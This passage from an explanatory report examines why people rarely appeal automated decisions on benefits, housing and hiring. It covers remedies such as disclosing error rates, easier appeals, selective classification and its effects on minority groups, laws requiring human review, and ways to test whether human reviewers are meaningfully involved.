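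There is some evidence that people prefer machines for reasons other than convenience. Most participants in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment chose the algorithm, although choosing the human would have taken no extra time or effort. So trust could explain why some people don't opt out of automated decisions, though not necessarily why some don't appeal.

Asking people why they didn't appeal may understate their trust in the machine. Someone who believes that a refusal was correct will say that she had no reason to appeal, and the researcher can't tell from this whether she trusted the machine too much, knew that she didn't qualify, or never thought about the machine. To separate these cases, the researcher would have to find out whether the refusal was right and whether she would have challenged the same refusal from a human.

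The reasons also overlap, so there may be no single correct percentage of people who don't appeal because of each one. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 wrongly refused tenants who don't appeal, 500 think the screening software rarely makes mistakes, and 400 of those 500 also don't know that they can appeal. A survey might find that half of the tenants trusted the software. But if the landlord convinced all 500 that it often made mistakes, and said nothing about appeals, at most 100 more people would appeal, because the other 400 still wouldn't know that they could.

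## Rules and designs that do not rely on the person asking

A landlord who uses screening software could make appeals easier, or have staff check some refusals before anyone complains. Such checks can help tenants who trust the software too much, as well as those who don't know they can appeal or are afraid to. Persuading tenants that the software makes mistakes helps only the first group, and does little for them if they don't know about appeals either.

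### Telling people how often the system is wrong

The man who lost $1,200 in unemployment payments did not appeal because he thought the software got one cut in twenty wrong, when the true figure was three in eight. The agency could have corrected this belief by rechecking a random sample of cuts and stating in its letters to claimants how many it had changed. If staff had changed 60 out of 200, he would have known that he had about a 30 per cent chance of winning, even allowing for reviewers' mistakes, and that an appeal was well worth an afternoon.

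Other true figures could mislead him, such as the software's accuracy across all claims or the overturn rate among people who chose to appeal. A typical waiting time is more useful than the maximum.

In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested whether a warning about errors changes how people use a system. The 93 participants, mostly students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they picked the best five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard that rated each one. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' own pages.

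One group got basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. By some measures, the warned group checked more. For the first job, they opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed ratings, compared with 8.3 for the other group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds on transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds.

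The warned group also rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72 in the other group. But their decisions weren't significantly better. For the first job, they picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants, compared with 4.10 in the other group. For the second, they averaged 4.39, compared with 4.46. The task may have been too easy for a warning to make much difference.

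The popular article *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) reports that participants chose suitable candidates more often after learning about error rates and built-in biases. In fact, the warning participants received gave no error rate and didn't mention bias, and their checking improved but their choices did not.

Everyone in this experiment was an operator. The closest test on affected people is by Xia and colleagues, whose participants imagined being loan applicants and found appeals more attractive after learning that a human's revision could also go against them. That information was about the reviewer, though, and neither experiment told refused applicants how often the system was wrong and then counted their appeals.

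### Making it easier to ask

An easier appeal can help people even if they still trust the software too much. Suppose the man could ask for a review by pressing a button and confirming his name, which would take $2 worth of his time instead of $60. Appealing would then be worthwhile if he thought the chance that the cut was wrong was more than one in 480. He believes it is one in twenty, so he would appeal without changing his mind about the software, even if he expected the reviewer to correct only one error in ten.

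The button works best if the agency asks for evidence after it receives the request, and only for what it doesn't already have. A reviewer may need the man's payslips, but if the man has to find them before he can ask for a review, the request will again take him an afternoon.

A short deadline for claimants excludes people who were ill or whose letter went to an old address. Giving the agency a deadline limits how long claimants wait, particularly if the agency has to restore the payment whenever it is late.

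The agency can also promise that asking for a review won't make things worse. The claimant who feared a one in ten chance of a $4,000 investigation into his claims history would benefit from a rule that reviewers may look only at the disputed cut and may not increase it. But he has to believe the promise. Travellers already had the right to opt out of face recognition at American airports, and many of those who told the Algorithmic Justice League that they had opted out also reported bad treatment.

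Easier appeals could overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose the software makes 1,000 cuts a month, 375 of them wrongly, and reviewers have 200 hours for appeals. If 400 people appeal, including 150 with wrong cuts, each case gets half an hour. Reviewers who correct four in five errors would then put 120 cuts right. If all 1,000 people appeal, each case gets 12 minutes. If reviewers correct only two in five errors because they are rushed, they would put 150 cuts right. A 150 per cent rise in appeals would then produce only 25 per cent more corrections. The agency would have to hire more reviewers to get the full benefit of the button.

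### Letting the software choose cases for human review

An organisation can also send cases to a human before anyone asks, as the Blueprint recommended for high-risk matters. If checking every case is too expensive, the organisation has to choose which ones to check. Selective classification lets the model decide a case only if its confidence, a score for how likely its answer is to be right, passes a threshold. The other cases go to a human.

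Two figures describe how well this works. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides. Selective risk is its error rate on those cases:

selective risk = wrong decisions by the model ÷ all decisions by the model

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It should also lower selective risk, provided that the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method for setting the threshold. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method tries different thresholds on cases with known answers. For each threshold, it calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It looks for the threshold that keeps this figure below the acceptable rate while leaving as many cases as possible to the model.

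The method was tested on networks that label photographs. On one standard collection, a network that was wrong about 6.5 per cent of the time got its error rate below 1 per cent by answering only about 79 per cent of the time. ImageNet is a harder collection, and an answer there counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. On that measure, the method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2 per cent, with 99.9 per cent probability, while the network labelled almost 60 per cent of the photographs.

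The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and someone must know the right answers for those earlier cases. People can easily label photographs of dogs, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't use the same method to measure how many of its refusals were wrong.

To see how selective classification affects different people, suppose a benefits agency's model decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The agency then starts sending humans the 200 cases in which the model is least confident. These include 60 of the errors, leaving the model with 800 cases and 40 errors. Its coverage is now 80 per cent, and its error rate has halved from 10 to 5 per cent. The table splits these cases between a majority and a minority group.

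| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the model decides everything | 60 (7.5%) | 40 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Cases sent to humans | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Errors among those cases | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Cases left to the model | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Errors among those cases | 15 (2.3%) | 25 (15.6%) | 40 (5%) |

Human review catches three-quarters of the model's errors about the majority but only three-eighths of those about the minority, even though the agency's rule of sending humans one in five cases from each group looks fair. Review therefore raises the ratio of the minority's error rate to the majority's from 2.7 to 6.7.

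The final decisions also depend on the human reviewers. If they correct four in five of the errors sent to them and make no new ones, 24 errors about the majority and 28 about the minority remain. Both groups are better off than before, but the minority, a fifth of the claimants, now suffer more than half of the errors.

The 40 errors left to the model are a problem for any design of this kind, because the model was confident about them and so did not refer them. The tenant with someone else's eviction on her file could easily be such a case. The screening program would probably be as confident about refusing her as about refusing a tenant who really had been evicted, since the data show an eviction either way. Selective classification can find cases that look doubtful given the data, but it can't detect false data that look clear.

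Some systems don't produce a confidence score. Australia's Robodebt software, for example, had no measure of how likely its averages were to be wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has warned against relying on software to hand over unusual cases. According to its *TechDispatch #2/2025*, systems often can't assess their own limits, and may carry on even when they detect uncertainty unless someone has designed them to stop.

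Random checks can catch some of the errors that the model makes with high confidence. If the agency rechecked 80 of the 800 cases left to the model, it would expect to find four of the 40 errors. The people affected by the other 36 would get no immediate help, and the EDPS notes that checks after the fact may come too late even for those in the sample. But finding one misattributed eviction could lead the company to search for others like it. The agency could also check more minority cases than a simple random sample would include, because most of the remaining errors are in those cases.

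### Groups that the model gets confidently wrong

The widening gap in the example also occurs with real data. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested selective classification on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020). Average accuracy improved on all five as the models answered fewer cases, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little.

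In one task, the model judged how two sentences were logically related. When it answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 35 to 25 per cent for the worst-served group and from 23 to 5 per cent for the next worst. In another task, recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the same approach lowered its accuracy for the worst-served group. The more confident the model was about people in that group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

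Misleading patterns in the training data can make a model confident in a wrong answer. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model that learns from X-rays may come to rely on the tube as a sign of fluid. It may then miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. A confidence threshold won't send such a patient to a doctor if the model assigns high confidence to a healthy result.

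Jones and colleagues also proved a result that helps to explain the pattern. If the model's correct and incorrect answers about a group are spread across confidence levels in a certain regular way, raising the threshold improves accuracy for that group when the model is right more than half the time and reduces it when the model is right less than half the time. Average accuracy is usually well above half, so an organisation that looks only at the average could see an improvement while accuracy falls for a small group.

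One remedy was to train the model to do as well as possible on whichever group had the worst results. This made error rates more similar across groups, and higher thresholds then helped all of them. However, developers need to know which group each training example belongs to, and they often don't.

Other researchers have built fairness into the decision to refer. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) adjust an existing model's output to meet limits on both unfairness and the share of cases it declines to decide. The adjustment requires no further cases with known answers. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) require that when a model predicting a quantity, such as income, answers fewer cases, its predictions improve for every subgroup.

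A threshold can also send too many people from a minority to a human, because models often have less data about small groups and are less confident about them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes that a model should decline to decide only when there is enough evidence to reject both possible answers for a subgroup, so that it doesn't single people out merely because their group is small.

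Being sent to a human can help or disadvantage applicants, depending on how fast and accurate the review is. A minority group that is referred more often benefits if a clerk looks at each file within a day and corrects most errors, but gains nothing and loses time if the clerk takes three weeks and then confirms the refusal. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that extra referrals could amount to indirect discrimination under Britain's Equality Act, because applicants from some groups would wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they got.

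Sargeant and colleagues analyse an arrangement in which a human always makes the final decision and the system withholds the model's uncertain predictions. They think it would be legally safer to show these predictions with a yellow flag. For example, the system might flag every prediction that puts the chance of repayment between 25 and 75 per cent. All applicants would then go through the same process, and the lender could still use the information in the prediction. But they don't claim that flags improve decisions. A loan officer might ignore the flag, or use it as an excuse to refuse someone the model would have accepted.

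### Laws that wait for a request

Some laws require human involvement even if no one asks for it, while others only give people a way to request it. The table shows some of the main rules as of October 2026.

| Rule | Required without a request | Available on request | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | No significant decisions by automation alone, with exceptions | Human intervention, under some of the exceptions | May 2018 |
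| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | – | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | – | An explanation of the system's role in a decision | August 2026 on the original timetable |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Tighter limits where decisions use sensitive data | Human intervention | February 2026 |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | – | An opt-out or an appeal to a human | January 2027 |
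| California's health insurance law, SB 1120 | A licensed professional decides whether treatment is medically necessary | – | January 2025 |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | – | Human review of an adverse decision | January 2027 |

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. It therefore applies whether or not anyone invokes it, even though it is worded as a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The exceptions are wide. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract or if the person has explicitly consented, and it then has to provide human review only if the person asks.

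SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if a bank relied on it heavily. Barot (2024), in *Believing or doubting*, an article from the French data protection authority's research laboratory, interprets the ruling as a judgement that the bank's staff weren't meaningfully involved because they always followed the score. On either interpretation, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends.

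This is a difficulty for selective classification because the cases the model keeps are still decided by automation alone. Barot considers a similar arrangement, in which an algorithm decides whether a human or a machine should handle each case, and concludes that it doesn't satisfy EU law unless there are several layers of human intervention.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. This covers many systems used for hiring, credit and public benefits. These requirements apply whether or not anyone asks for a review, but Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every decision.

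These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so the delay may not cover it. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, so one could argue that people can't use it until the rules on those systems take effect.

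Britain has moved towards relying on people to request human review. It used to have its own version of Article 22, with similar exceptions, but the 2025 Act lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British claimant who never reads the notice could therefore miss a human check that the older rule might have required.

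California's privacy rules require companies to tell people before they use automation for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans. People can then opt out, but a company generally doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Companies would probably prefer to offer appeals, because a human then has to review only disputed decisions. Appeals let applicants see the result before deciding whether to seek human review, but applicants have to act after a refusal.

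Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. Under the replacement, people can still ask for human review, but again only after a decision has gone against them.

California's health insurance law doesn't rely on patients to ask for human review. Software may help process a claim, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Because patients appeal so few refusals, this rule could protect many more people than a better appeals process would. But it could achieve little if doctors sign refusals in batches, as ProPublica reported they did at Cigna.

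### When human involvement is meaningful

Lawmakers have tried to stop a merely formal sign-off from counting as human involvement. Under California's privacy rules, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The British Act treats a decision as solely automated unless there was "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can add detail on what that means.

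The EDPS uses four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and the intention to do the job properly. In the rejected tenant's case, the reviewer must be able to reopen her application, see the eviction record, and accept her without getting into trouble, and must want to find out whether the record is hers.

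Real arrangements often fail to meet one of these conditions. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The EDPS also describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who tended to put their company's interests first and were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one. A reviewer with plenty of time and authority might therefore still side with the landlord.

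Giving people legal responsibility may not be enough. A third group in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues read that Article 22 obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They didn't check significantly more or choose better applicants than the group with basic instructions. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a small effect.

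Changing the order of work might help more. The results of Agudo and colleagues support having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's answer. The EDPS also suggests having two reviewers assess it separately, so that neither influences the other. Barot favours having people form an independent view, but notes that they may then cling to it. For example, a reviewer who has written "refuse" on the file might ignore a correct recommendation to accept.

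It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether these rules and designs work. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers accepted its rating 95 per cent of the time. The officers may seldom think about the rating, but a perfect reviewer would accept it just as often if the system were right 95 per cent of the time.

Airports have a better test for the staff who watch X-ray screens. Software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag and tells the screener whether they caught it. This keeps screeners alert and measures how many threats they miss. Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in hiring software for a similar purpose.

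A benefits agency could do the same with its reviewers by adding 50 invented cases, each containing a known mistake, to their normal work. If the reviewers corrected 40, r would be about 0.8, at least for mistakes of that kind. If they corrected five, r would be about 0.1, and the agency would know that sending them more cases was unlikely to help many claimants. The agency would also have to include some correct refusals, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed every decision would get a perfect score.
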